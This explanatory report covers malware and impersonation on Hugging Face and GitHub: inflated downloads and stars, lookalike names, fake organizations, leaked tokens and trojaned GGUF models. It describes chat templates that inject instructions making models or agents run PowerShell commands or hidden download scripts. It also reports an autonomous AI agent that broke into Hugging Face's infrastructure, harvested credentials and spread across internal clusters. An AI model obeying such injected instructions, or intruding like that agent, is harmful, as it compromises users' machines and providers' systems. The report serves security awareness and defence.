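On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malicious code in "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", the repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description page almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. They changed only the instructions, which told visitors to copy the repository to their computer and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. On Windows, this silently downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

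The repository reached first place in less than 18 hours and by then had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer reported it to Hugging Face, whose security team confirmed that it broke the terms of service and removed it.

Over the eighteen hours, the counter rose by about 3.8 downloads a second on average. Some models get far more, but largely because software requests them automatically, and no such software existed for a repository that had appeared the day before.

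HiddenLayer doesn't explain how the attackers produced the downloads, but it may not have been difficult. One script requesting the same small file four times a second would have been enough, unless the hub filters out such traffic. Faking the same number for a dataset would take more work. The five-minute rule allows one internet address only 216 downloads in 18 hours, so the attackers would have needed about 1,130 addresses.

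The likes probably did more than the downloads to raise the repository's ranking. If the trending rank depends mainly on recent likes, as the evidence suggests, a few hundred accounts could put a repository near the top. The 244,000 downloads would then mainly have reassured people who had already found the page.

### What the account names show

HiddenLayer also looked at the names of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository. It found that 504 were made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 fitted neither pattern.

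This is strong evidence that software generated most of the names. One such name would prove little, because many real people put digits after their name and some websites suggest an adjective and a noun as a username. HiddenLayer doesn't say how common such names are among ordinary users of the hub. But even if half of all genuine users had them, the chance of finding them on 657 of 667 independent accounts would be practically zero.

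The names don't show who controlled the accounts. The attackers may have created them or bought the likes from a seller, whose accounts may well have liked harmless repositories too. The names also give no information about the downloads, since downloading a public model doesn't require an account.

Some of the same accounts followed another user, "anthfu", who had uploaded six model repositories on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier, with names such as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" and "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF". All six contained a `loader.py` that worked almost the same way as the one in the fake Privacy Filter and fetched its command from the same web address. The shared address is much stronger evidence that the two accounts are linked than the shared followers are, because unrelated customers can buy followers from the same seller.

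The number of real victims is unknown. The attack only affected people who downloaded the repository and ran one of its files on Windows, because it failed silently on Linux and macOS. The download count doesn't help estimate how many people did this, since we don't know how many downloads were real. If one in a hundred was real, there were about 2,400 real downloads, and if one in ten thousand was, there were about 24. HiddenLayer's report rules out neither number. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats HiddenLayer's figures and its suspicion that they were inflated, but doesn't give a count of infections either.

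### Six million suspected fake stars on GitHub

One exposed case can't show how common fake engagement is. Researchers have studied the question at scale on GitHub, where sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100 and some users trade them with each other. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched public records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

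The program StarScout ignores account names and looks for two patterns of behaviour that sellers of stars find hard to avoid. One is the use of throwaway accounts, which give one star and then go quiet. To find them, StarScout picks out accounts that have only ever starred one repository and have done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Real people sometimes do this too, so it counts these accounts only where at least 50 of them starred the same repository.

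A seller who reuses accounts leaves a different trace, because the same accounts keep starring the same repositories. StarScout looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Twenty-five strangers might star the same popular project in one month, but it is very strange for members of the same small group to do so for nine other projects as well.

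The two searches found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million of them from accounts that acted together. Some of these stars were on well-known projects that had probably not bought any, and He and colleagues think that fake accounts star such projects to look normal. They therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than a tenth of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. That left 3.81 million suspected fake stars, given to 18,617 repositories by about 301,000 accounts.

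Nobody outside GitHub can check directly whether a star is fake, so the researchers tested the program in other ways. The program detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. About 90% of the 18,617 suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This suggests most of the suspicions were right, though He and colleagues warn that some repositories may have been wrongly suspected. The program would also miss anyone who bought fewer than 50 stars.

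Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month, but a much larger share of the repositories gaining attention used them. In July 2024, the worst month, 3,499 repositories had used fake stars, or about one in six of those that gained at least 50 stars that month.

Most of the deleted repositories had names that promised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably malware. Among about 580 surviving repositories that the researchers read through, 23% were spam or malware. The next largest group, at 17%, related to AI. Many of these belonged to start-ups or accompanied academic papers, so some buyers seem to have had more ordinary motives.

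### Real stars followed for less than two months

Few of these campaigns reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared on GitHub's trending page. The true number is probably higher, because the archive the researchers used covers only five programming languages. He et al. credit GitHub's ranking formula with filtering out most of the rest. Another possible reason is that 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, which left them little time to trend.

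Hugging Face may be easier to manipulate than GitHub, because likes are so scarce there that 667 likes stand out far more than 667 GitHub stars would. However, we know about "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" partly because it reached the top, and we don't know how many similar attempts failed.

He and colleagues also examined whether fake stars attract real ones. They predicted each repository's new real stars in a given month from its real and fake stars in earlier months, controlling for lasting differences between repositories and for changes that affected all of GitHub. The table shows how much the number of new real stars changed after a 1% increase in real or fake stars.

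| Time after the increase | After 1% more real stars | After 1% more fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| One month | +0.36% | +0.07% |
| Two months | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Later months | +0.10% | −0.04% |

On these figures, doubling a repository's fake stars in one month would be followed by about 5% more real stars the next month, compared with about 29% more after doubling its real stars. After two months, fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real stars, perhaps because visitors noticed that little else was happening in the repository.

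These are correlations, and He and colleagues point out that another factor may explain them. Inexperienced developers, for example, might be more likely to buy stars and less likely to attract real ones. The small effect is consistent with the experiment by Shen and Sood, who bought stars for randomly chosen Python packages and detected no increase in downloads.

Fake stars were also a poor sign that anybody used the software. The researchers found 738 packages in software registries linked to repositories with fake stars. The typical one had 380 stars, yet no other public package or GitHub repository depended on it.

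These findings suggest that buying stars is a waste of money for an honest start-up, but they don't apply to people who spread malware, who need only a few visitors to run a file before GitHub deletes the repository. Losing real stars in the third month doesn't matter if the repository lasts only ten days. One malicious repository in the study had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. It posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. He and colleagues presume that a person who posted a warning on its page was a victim. If so, the attack worked at least once, though that doesn't show that the stars persuaded anyone.

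### Accounts that star each other

On 1 December 2026 JFrog reported a much larger campaign that used both sites. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes how attackers put up 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that advertised game cheats and bots and were linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories. These Spaces didn't need to contain any AI, because a Space can be an ordinary web page.

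The repositories belonged to 1,557 GitHub accounts, all registered in mid-November. To make the repositories look trustworthy, the accounts gave each other around 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 per repository. The newest batch appeared over about 11 hours, with one new repository every half minute.

The attackers in this campaign faked popularity on GitHub. On Hugging Face, they relied instead on 175 older accounts, most of them created in 2025, with about 20 Spaces each. JFrog thinks they had hijacked some of these accounts. An account's age is therefore weak evidence that the person now using it is honest.

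JFrog followed one of the links, which was for a supposed Roblox game tool. It led through GitHub to an outside download page with a badge stating that none of 72 antivirus programs had found a problem. There was no scan report to support the badge, and the installer contained a program for stealing passwords and game accounts. JFrog reported the network to both companies, which are investigating. GitHub had already removed an earlier wave of about 500 repositories.

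Nobody has established how many people ran the installer, and the figures for this campaign count pages and repositories. Once the attackers had a script that could create accounts and hand out stars, adding another thousand repositories probably took little extra effort. A campaign like this should be easy to detect afterwards, because more than 1,500 new accounts starring each other's repositories within a few weeks is an extreme case of the group behaviour that StarScout is designed to find.

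Fake stars have also pushed AI tools up GitHub's lists. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine repositories, flagged on 30 November, that posed as Windows versions of popular tools and models, including FLUX, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. Nine new accounts had posted them within two hours. The repositories contained no real code and sent visitors to an outside page with instructions to paste in a command or open a password-protected archive. The guide suggests checking whether a repository with hundreds of stars has any watchers (people who have asked GitHub to notify them of changes). These repositories had none, presumably because the attackers had paid only for stars.

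### Harmless first, harmful later

An attacker can also publish a model that works, let it gather real users and then make it harmful. The attacker doesn't have to fake the download count, and careful early users who report that the model is fine are correct at the time.

The nearest example on Hugging Face is the account "Mir2k", which Düzgün found in the November 2026 scan. On 22 November, the account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected soon, such as "Qwen4-27B". The other two received working models, one that day and one on 24 November. Both were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests.

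The trojan was in both files from the start, stored after the model's weights. Programs that run GGUF models never read that part, so the models answered normally and the trojan did nothing. The chat template was harmless at first, but on 26 November the attacker replaced it in both models with one containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. Pasting the command into PowerShell extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The first version of the command looked for the file only in one fixed location in the Downloads folder. About nine hours later, the attacker replaced it with one that searched all the user's folders.

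People who had downloaded the models before 26 November therefore had the trojan without the instruction that set it off, and were fairly safe unless they downloaded the model again. Their downloads still helped the attacker by making the models look established to later visitors. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that by 27 November one model had 1,488 downloads and the other 458. Both figures are high for the hub.

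Mir2k waited only two to four days, but an attacker trying to build a reputation could wait for months. Attackers don't even need to change the repository. The fake Privacy Filter's loader fetched a command from an outside web page each time it ran, so the attackers could have switched the command between harmless and harmful without leaving a trace in the repository's version history.

Düzgün's scan also found three identical models, from an account called "timdedid", that targeted AI agents. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

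The five models had a total of 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The headline of Düzgün's report calls these "2400+ Victims", although its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes this discrepancy and says the number of infected computers is unknown. That number is probably far below 2,428, since merely loading one of the models did nothing. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 2,807 downloads by 28 November. Some of the extra downloads may have come from researchers who had read about the models and wanted to examine them.

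Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one "timdedid" model was still available on Ollama that day, with 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that it was the same file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one Düzgün had published.

### What the scan could find

The scan found five malicious repositories out of 3,273,389, or about one in 650,000. It looked only for particular tricks, so the true number of malicious models could be much higher.

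Düzgün's method looks for hidden data in GGUF files and for suspicious instructions in chat templates. A GGUF file begins with a table that shows where each block of weights starts and how large it is, so a program can calculate where the last block ends. Anything after that point isn't part of the model. The check works even if the attacker has compressed the hidden program so that it no longer looks like one, as Mir2k did in one of the two models. Antivirus programs flagged neither file. The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. It also read 572,184 chat templates, which other model formats use too, without running them.

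These checks would not catch the attack in "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", which was in an ordinary Python file next to the model. They would also miss a page that only sends visitors to a harmful program on another site. Researchers showed in 2021 that they could hide malware in the weights themselves by slightly changing the numbers, without changing the file's length. A model trained to misbehave would also pass, because it contains no hidden program.

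The scan took place on 26 November, the day Mir2k changed the templates. One day earlier, the templates would have looked clean, and only the extra data at the end of the files could have exposed the models. The scan also covered only repositories that were still public, so it missed those that Hugging Face had already removed.

Broader scans flag far more models. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models by May and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or more than one model in a hundred. Many of the flagged files are presumably harmless, since a file can run code without doing anything bad. Because Protect AI counted possible dangers and Düzgün counted only confirmed attacks of two kinds, the number of malicious models on the hub probably lies between five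 and 51,700.

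## What does an organization's name or badge prove?

An organization's name on Hugging Face proves only that somebody registered it while it was available. A verified badge is evidence that someone in the organization has an email address at a certain web domain. Neither shows whether the organization's models and datasets are safe, or which of its members uploaded them.

### How an account gets a name and a badge

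Anyone with an account can create an organization by filling in a form. According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, the founder can then add members individually, by shared link or by bulk email. The instructions don't mention any check that the founder works for the company whose name they use. Each name can belong to only one account, so the first person to claim it keeps it until they give it up.

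Verification is optional and comes later. An administrator enters the organization's email domain, which must match one of the administrator's email addresses, according to the settings page quoted in a forum post, *Access control for organization with verified name*. Colleagues with confirmed addresses at the domain can then join with one click.

Hugging Face also reviews each request. In *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF asked why a new organization was stuck on "pending". Someone who was apparently an employee replied that the team regularly reviews these requests and that the badge would appear soon if everything looked good.

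It isn't clear what Hugging Face's reviewers look for, and this matters because an email address is fairly weak evidence of authority, since every student at a university may have one. The reviewers may well turn down a student who tries to verify an account in the university's name, but visitors can't tell how carefully they looked. GitHub asks for more than an email address. To get the badge described in *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*, an organization has to add a record to the domain's settings, which normally only the people who run the domain can do.

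A verified organization's page shows its web address near the badge. This address is worth checking because an attacker could buy a domain that resembles a company's and ask Hugging Face to verify it. If the reviewers didn't notice the resemblance, the attacker would get a badge that accurately confirms control of that domain.

Hugging Face's documentation is unclear about whether the verified badge costs money. *Advanced Security*, which covers features of the paid Team and Enterprise plans, describes a setting that makes new users with matching email addresses wait for an administrator's approval. It says this setting also puts a verified badge on the organization's page. Read literally, that ties the badge to a paid plan.

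Other evidence suggests that the badge is free. The plan comparison in Hugging Face's *Team & Enterprise plans* doesn't list it as a paid feature, and the reply to KhalidF treated upgrading as a separate matter. Hugging Face's own organization page shows "Team", the name of a paid plan, and "Verified" as separate marks. The page for Waymark, a creative AI company, shows "Verified" without any plan label. The "Team" label isn't evidence of identity, because any organization can buy that plan for $20 per user per month.

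### What the badge leaves out

Waymark's account has three members, three followers and no public models. There is nothing wrong with that, but it shows that an organization can get the badge without publishing a model. Waymark's first model would come from a verified organization before anyone had tried it.

Verified organizations don't necessarily document licences better either. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models and datasets with common open licences included the full licence text and a copyright notice, as those licences require. Omitting these isn't a security problem, but it is something anyone can check. Only 7 of 462 models and datasets from prominent verified organizations (1.5%) had both, compared with 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models in the whole sample.

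The badge also doesn't show who inside the organization can publish. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that any member with the "write" role can change every model the organization owns, so an attacker needs to take over only one such account. Hugging Face goes further in an article promoting its paid plans, claiming that in free organizations "everyone has access to everything". This seems overstated, since free organizations can also give members more limited roles.

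Tighter controls require a paid plan. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes how administrators can restrict each team to its own repositories. Paying organizations can also require every member to use two-factor authentication, which means logging in with both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Visitors can't tell from the badge whether an organization uses either control. They may not be able to see its members either, because paid plans let organizations hide the member list.

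Hugging Face also labels individual changes to a repository "Verified". Git lets people enter any name and email address as the author of a change. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) explains that authors can prevent this kind of impersonation by signing their changes with a cryptographic key, and the hub adds the label if the signature matches a key on the author's profile. Jiang and colleagues found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%), and only two verified organizations had any such repositories.

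### Why a missing badge tells you little

In the same 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues collected data from the organizations' web pages and found that 199 of 6,243 (3.19%) were verified. The hub has since grown enormously, and nobody seems to have published a newer count, so the current share could be quite different.

Because so few organizations have the badge, its absence is almost no evidence that an account is fake. Suppose that 99% of organizations are genuine, that 3.19% of the genuine ones have the badge, and that no fake ones do. An organization without the badge then has about a 98.97% chance of being genuine, down from 99%. Anyone who avoided every organization without the badge would reject nearly all the genuine ones.

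A missing badge is stronger evidence of impersonation when an account claims to belong to a large company. Many of the 6,243 organizations may have been student groups or small projects with no domain to verify, while large companies have domains and good reasons to protect their names. Jiang and colleagues didn't report large companies separately, but if nine in ten of these companies' genuine accounts were verified, for example, a missing badge would cut the odds that an account in such a company's name is genuine by a factor of ten. So it makes sense to be suspicious of an unverified account in the name of a large bank, but not of an unverified university research group.

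### Accounts in other companies' names

In 2024, Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reported that people had registered fake accounts in the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Protect AI found them while scanning more than 500,000 models. Several of the accounts held models with malicious code, and the report describes two cases in detail.

The account "alshaya" used the name of Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer, and offered a file called `mobilenet.pth`, named after a well-known family of small image-recognition models. When a program loaded the file, hidden code collected the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent them to an outside server. Hugging Face's scan had not flagged the file.

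The other account, "facebook-llama", resembled "meta-llama", where Meta publishes its Llama models. One of its repositories contained Python files that ran if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. When run, the files sent a request to webhook.site, a public service that records the requests it receives.

Protect AI doesn't report that these Python files stole anything, so somebody may have been testing whether anyone would run them. *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, a March 2024 blog post by a red-teamer (someone who attacks organizations with their permission to find weaknesses), suggests that many of the malicious models then on the hub came from other red-teamers and from people seeking rewards for finding security flaws. Some of the red-teamer's own files had turned up in other people's articles about malicious models. Malicious code under a company's name therefore doesn't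 show that a criminal put it there.

A visitor who looked for a badge before downloading would presumably have avoided both accounts. But Protect AI notes that a missing badge is easy to overlook on the page, and people who download with code never see the badge.

### Organization confusion

A fake organization account can also fool the staff of the company it impersonates. The red-teamer calls this technique "organization confusion" and used it in authorized attacks on companies.

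An attacker can create an organization in a company's name without having an email address at the company, then invite employees through the hub. The invitation looks official because it comes from Hugging Face. Employees who accept may start uploading work to what they believe is their employer's account. The attacker, who runs the organization, can read and change everything they upload, including private models.

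Some employees looked for their company on the hub, found the fake organization and asked to join without being invited. The red-teamer let them in with write access, and some of them created public or private repositories.

This gave the red-teamer control of models that employees had made themselves and had no reason to distrust. Adding malware to one of these models is likely to work much better than publishing it in a new, unknown repository. The red-teamer considered organization confusion the most effective way they had found to expose people to malicious models, but didn't say how many companies they had tried it on or how many employees joined.

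The post proposed that Hugging Face require a matching email address from anyone who creates an organization, and that invitations come from the person who sends them. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have adopted the first proposal. The May 2026 version of its *Managing organizations* page still describes an open form and bulk email invitations, and mentions no check before an organization is created. Hugging Face may look for abuse in ways it doesn't advertise.

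Companies on Enterprise Plus, the most expensive plan, can stop their staff from joining other organizations, which should block the attack. But this helps only companies that already manage their employees' accounts on the hub. The easiest target is probably a company with no account of its own, because employees who search for the company will find only the attacker's account.

### People who convert and clean other people's work

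Many popular downloads come from people who didn't make the original model and don't claim to have made it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no model files, and the other 198 came from 61 publishers.

Converting a model to GGUF normally involves quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, for example with about 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model takes up less memory. This changes weights throughout the model, so nobody can check the result by comparing it directly with the original. A dishonest publisher could hide a deliberate change among the billions made by quantization.

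The best check is to repeat the conversion and see whether the new file is identical. Liu and Tsai found that none of the 198 repositories recorded everything needed to do this. Only 19 stated on their cards which release of the conversion software they had used. None recorded how the publisher had compiled it, and the GGUF format has no place for this information. Compilation matters because computers can round numbers slightly differently depending on the processor and on how the software was compiled. Two honest publishers who convert the same model may therefore produce different files, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

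Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the conversions in four Qwen repositories. Using only the information on the cards, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. They then supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a missing list of how strongly to compress each part. With these, 7 of the 8 files they were trying to reproduce matched exactly.

This is good evidence that the publishers made those seven files honestly, at least from their own full-precision copies of the models. But it took a research project to establish this, and ordinary users have to rely on the publisher's reputation. Digital signatures wouldn't solve this problem, because a dishonest publisher can also sign an altered model.

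Hugging Face verifies only organizations, so someone who has spent years publishing careful conversions from a personal account has no badge, just like someone who joined yesterday. Jewitt and colleagues list two groups that re-upload models, Unsloth AI and MLX Community, as verified, but this confirms only their domains and doesn't show that each conversion is faithful.

Since May 2026, Hugging Face has offered a "Base only" filter that lets visitors hide conversions and retrained copies (*Changelog*, 2026). The filter probably relies on what uploaders declare about their own models. If so, it hides a conversion when the uploader names the original model, but still shows a copy when the uploader falsely claims to be the original's author.

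People who clean or reproduce datasets depend on personal reputation too. For instance, the reproduction "mlabonne/open-perfectblend" comes from a personal account. Their work can be easier to check than a converted model. If someone has only removed duplicates and bad rows, a user can compare the copy with the original and see what was removed. The comparison is much less useful if they have also merged several sources or had a model rewrite the answers.

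### Genuine accounts in the wrong hands

An impostor can publish from a genuine account by using a leaked access token, which is a string of characters that lets a program act for a user without a password. Developers sometimes paste a token into a script and then publish the script with the token still in it.

In November 2023, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, an AI security company, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for leaked tokens. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of each search, so Lanyado ran many narrower searches, each for tokens that began with a different pair of letters. Lanyado then used Hugging Face's software to check whether each token still worked, whose it was and what it allowed.

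Lanyado (2023) reported in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that 1,681 working tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations. The tokens of 655 users allowed changes to repositories, and 77 of these users could make changes in an organization's account. Lasso had full control of the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, three well-known families of language models. To prove it, the company created a model repository called "test" in "meta-llama".

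The tokens also allowed changes to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. If an attacker had altered one, it would still have appeared at the correct address, with the real owner's followers, download count and any badge. Lanyado warned that attackers could have used this access to poison the data, but didn't report that anyone had tried.

Lanyado told the affected users and Hugging Face, and many of the organizations cancelled their tokens the same day. It is unclear whether anyone else had found the tokens first.

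Hugging Face has since made leaks less dangerous. By August 2024 it was scanning repositories for passwords and tokens and emailing the owner when it found one that worked. The scans should catch tokens left on the hub, but they don't cover code published on GitHub. Users can also create tokens that work only for particular repositories.

In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced a way for automated systems to publish without storing a token. An ordinary token stays valid until someone cancels it. For each job, the system instead receives a token that lasts about an hour and works for a single repository, according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*. This greatly reduces what a thief can do with a leaked token, but it doesn't help if an attacker takes over the GitHub project that publishes the model, because the hub will accept what that project sends.

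### The July 2026 intrusion

An intruder with enough access to the hub's servers could, in principle, change what people download without taking over anyone's account. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered an intrusion into part of its infrastructure, which it disclosed on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The attack began with a malicious dataset that used two flaws in Hugging Face's automatic processing of uploads to run code on one of the company's machines. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was behind it, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved.

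The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked the software packages it distributes and found them clean.

Later that month the company published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, summarizes some of its findings. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in its own released software, and no sign that the intruder had written to a database from the machines the company examined. As the post notes, this doesn't prove that the intruder was unable to make changes.

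The intruder therefore probably didn't alter any public repository, though the evidence for this comes largely from Hugging Face's own investigation. As a precaution, the company advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

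## How common are lookalike names, and whom do they catch?

Researchers reported in 2025 that about one model in 650 on Hugging Face had a name similar to a very popular model's, and that about a tenth of these lookalikes seemed harmful. Misspellings probably matter less on a model hub than among software packages. The best-known malicious models of 2026 had correctly spelled names, most of which could have belonged to a legitimate converted or retrained copy. People looking for a small or altered version of a famous model are therefore more at risk than people looking for the original.

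### Five kinds of lookalike name

Suppose that a laboratory called Bluefinch publishes a model at "bluefinch-ai/heron-7b". (Neither the laboratory nor the model exists. The "7b" is a common way to show that a model has seven billion weights.) An attacker who wanted to benefit from Heron's popularity could use any of these addresses:

| Kind of lookalike | Invented example | What differs |
|---|---|---|
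| Misspelling | bluefnich-ai/heron-7b | Two letters have changed places |
| Similar characters | b1uefinch-ai/heron-7b | The digit 1 replaces the letter l |
| Changed separators | bluefinchai/heron-7b | The hyphen in the account name is missing |
| Wrong account | bluefinch-research/heron-7b | The account sounds right but isn't Bluefinch's |
| Added word | quickmodels/heron-7b-tuned | A stranger's account offers a supposed variant |

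Misspellings mainly catch people who type an address by hand, and developers often type the names of software packages from memory. On a model hub, people are more likely to click a search result or copy a line from a tutorial, so they rarely reach a misspelled address by accident. They may still overlook a misspelling, a swapped character or a missing hyphen in a list of results.

Using a model's real name under the wrong account fools people who know the name but not exactly where the model's maker publishes. "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" worked this way. HiddenLayer wrote that it had "typosquatted" OpenAI's release, though nothing in the address is misspelled, so security companies evidently use the word for more than typing errors.

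*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes further kinds of lookalike name from software registries. Attackers have reordered words ("nmap-python" for "python-nmap"), used another country's spelling ("colourama" for "colorama") and picked a name with a similar meaning ("bzip" for "bz2file"). For registries whose addresses include the publisher's name, the paper adds "impersonation squatting", in which an attacker registers an account name similar to the real publisher's. Its example, "facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf", imitates "meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf" and comes from the fake Facebook account that Protect AI reported in 2024. Everything after the slash is identical, and because Meta owns Facebook, knowing who made Llama wouldn't help a visitor spot the fake.

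### Why honest and deceptive names look alike

Each package name on PyPI is unique across the whole site, so anyone imitating a package called "heron" has to change the name, and a careful reader can spot the change. On Hugging Face, a repository's name has to be unique only within its account. An attacker can therefore copy the name "heron-7b" exactly, and only the account name will differ.

Unfortunately, people are least likely to know the account name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* about GitHub, whose addresses have the same two parts. People remember a project's name, but its owner's name is often obscure and unrelated to it.

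An unfamiliar account is weak evidence of impersonation, because most converted and retrained models come from unfamiliar accounts. Their publishers usually keep the original model's name and add a description of the change to it.

Attackers can follow the same naming custom. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives the full names of the five malicious models from the November scan. The most downloaded was "Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF". "Huihui" seems to refer to a well-known publisher of altered models, "Qwen3.5-9B" is the original model, "abliterated" is the alteration, and "GGUF" is the file format. An honest person converting the same model might well have chosen the same name.

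All five names indicated a model with fewer restrictions. Four contained the word "uncensored", and the fifth was the "abliterated" one. A laboratory that trains a model to refuse certain requests is unlikely to publish a version without the refusals. People who want one generally have to get it from a stranger, so the advice to stick to official accounts doesn't help them.

The address "bluefinch-research/heron-7b" implies that Bluefinch published the model, and a visitor can check this by finding the laboratory's real account, for example through its website. "quickmodels/heron-7b-tuned" implies only that somebody retrained Heron. Checking that requires looking at the files, because the address would be the same if the repository contained a password stealer.

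### How many lookalikes are on the hub

The first large-scale study of lookalike names on Hugging Face appeared at the Internetware conference in June 2025. It covered models, datasets and organizations:

| | Examined | Lookalikes found | Rate | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 1 in 650 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful features |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 1 in 350 | 42.2% of a sample seemed to be deliberate impersonation |
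| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 1 in 420 | 4.8% were explicitly malicious |

The number of lookalikes found depends heavily on which names the researchers compared them with. For models, they used the 100 most downloaded, so a fake version of the 101st would not count unless its name also resembled one in the top 100.

Download rank is also a questionable guide to what attackers imitate. The most downloaded models include small, old ones that software fetches automatically, while several recent attackers have copied new releases that people were talking about. A search based on the top 100 would miss fakes of new models that hadn't yet reached that list, so the true number of lookalike models was probably well above 1,574.

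For datasets, the researchers instead used the top 100 on the trending list. That list changes constantly and seems to depend on recent likes, so it may leave out datasets that people have relied on for years. Because the comparison sets differ, the higher rate for datasets doesn't show that dataset names attract more imitation than model names.

The last column of the table can't be compared across rows either, because "explicitly malicious" is a much stricter standard than deliberate use of a famous name. A dataset may use such a name to get attention and still contain ordinary data. The 4.8% can't be a share of all 302 organizations, since that would be 14.5 of them, so the researchers presumably judged a sample here too.

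### From a similar name to a harmful one

The Internetware researchers call all 1,574 models "potentially malicious". But 10.4% of them is only about 164 models, or one in 6,200 of those examined. For the other nine in ten, the main ground for suspicion was the name, which is weak evidence on a hub full of derivatives. The researchers reported to Hugging Face everything they considered suspicious.

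Studies of other sites have also found that most lookalikes aren't malicious. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues randomly sampled 626 suspiciously named software packages that earlier malware checks had not flagged. Of the 601 still available, they judged 464 (77.2%) to be harmless. They believed the other 137 had been set up for later attacks, with misleading names but no malware yet. These judgments were partly a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers independently labeled the same 200 packages, their agreement was 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

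Some lookalikes become harmful only after they are published. The same paper examined 240 malicious packages with confusing names on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. In 32 of them (13.3%), the malware arrived at least five days after the package first appeared. A lookalike model that is harmless on the day of a scan may also become harmful later, so 10.4% could be too low.

Counts of lookalikes can also be too high when the original has a generic name. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) took ten popular apps built on language models and generated 14,520 variations of their names. They then searched for these names in a dataset of more than 730,000 apps from stores such as OpenAI's GPT Store. Of the 206 matches, 114 came from adding a word such as "pro" or "AI", and the rest came from other methods, including misspellings.

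More than half of those matches (106) resembled an app called "Python", which is also the name of a programming language. Another 69 resembled "Image Generator" or "Logo Creator". Only two resembled "Canva", the name of a real design company. Somebody who publishes a Python tutor has a good reason to put "Python" in its name, so many of these matches were probably not meant to deceive.

Model names can become generic in the same way. Thousands of repositories have "llama" in their names because they contain something derived from Llama, and a search for similar names will return many of them.

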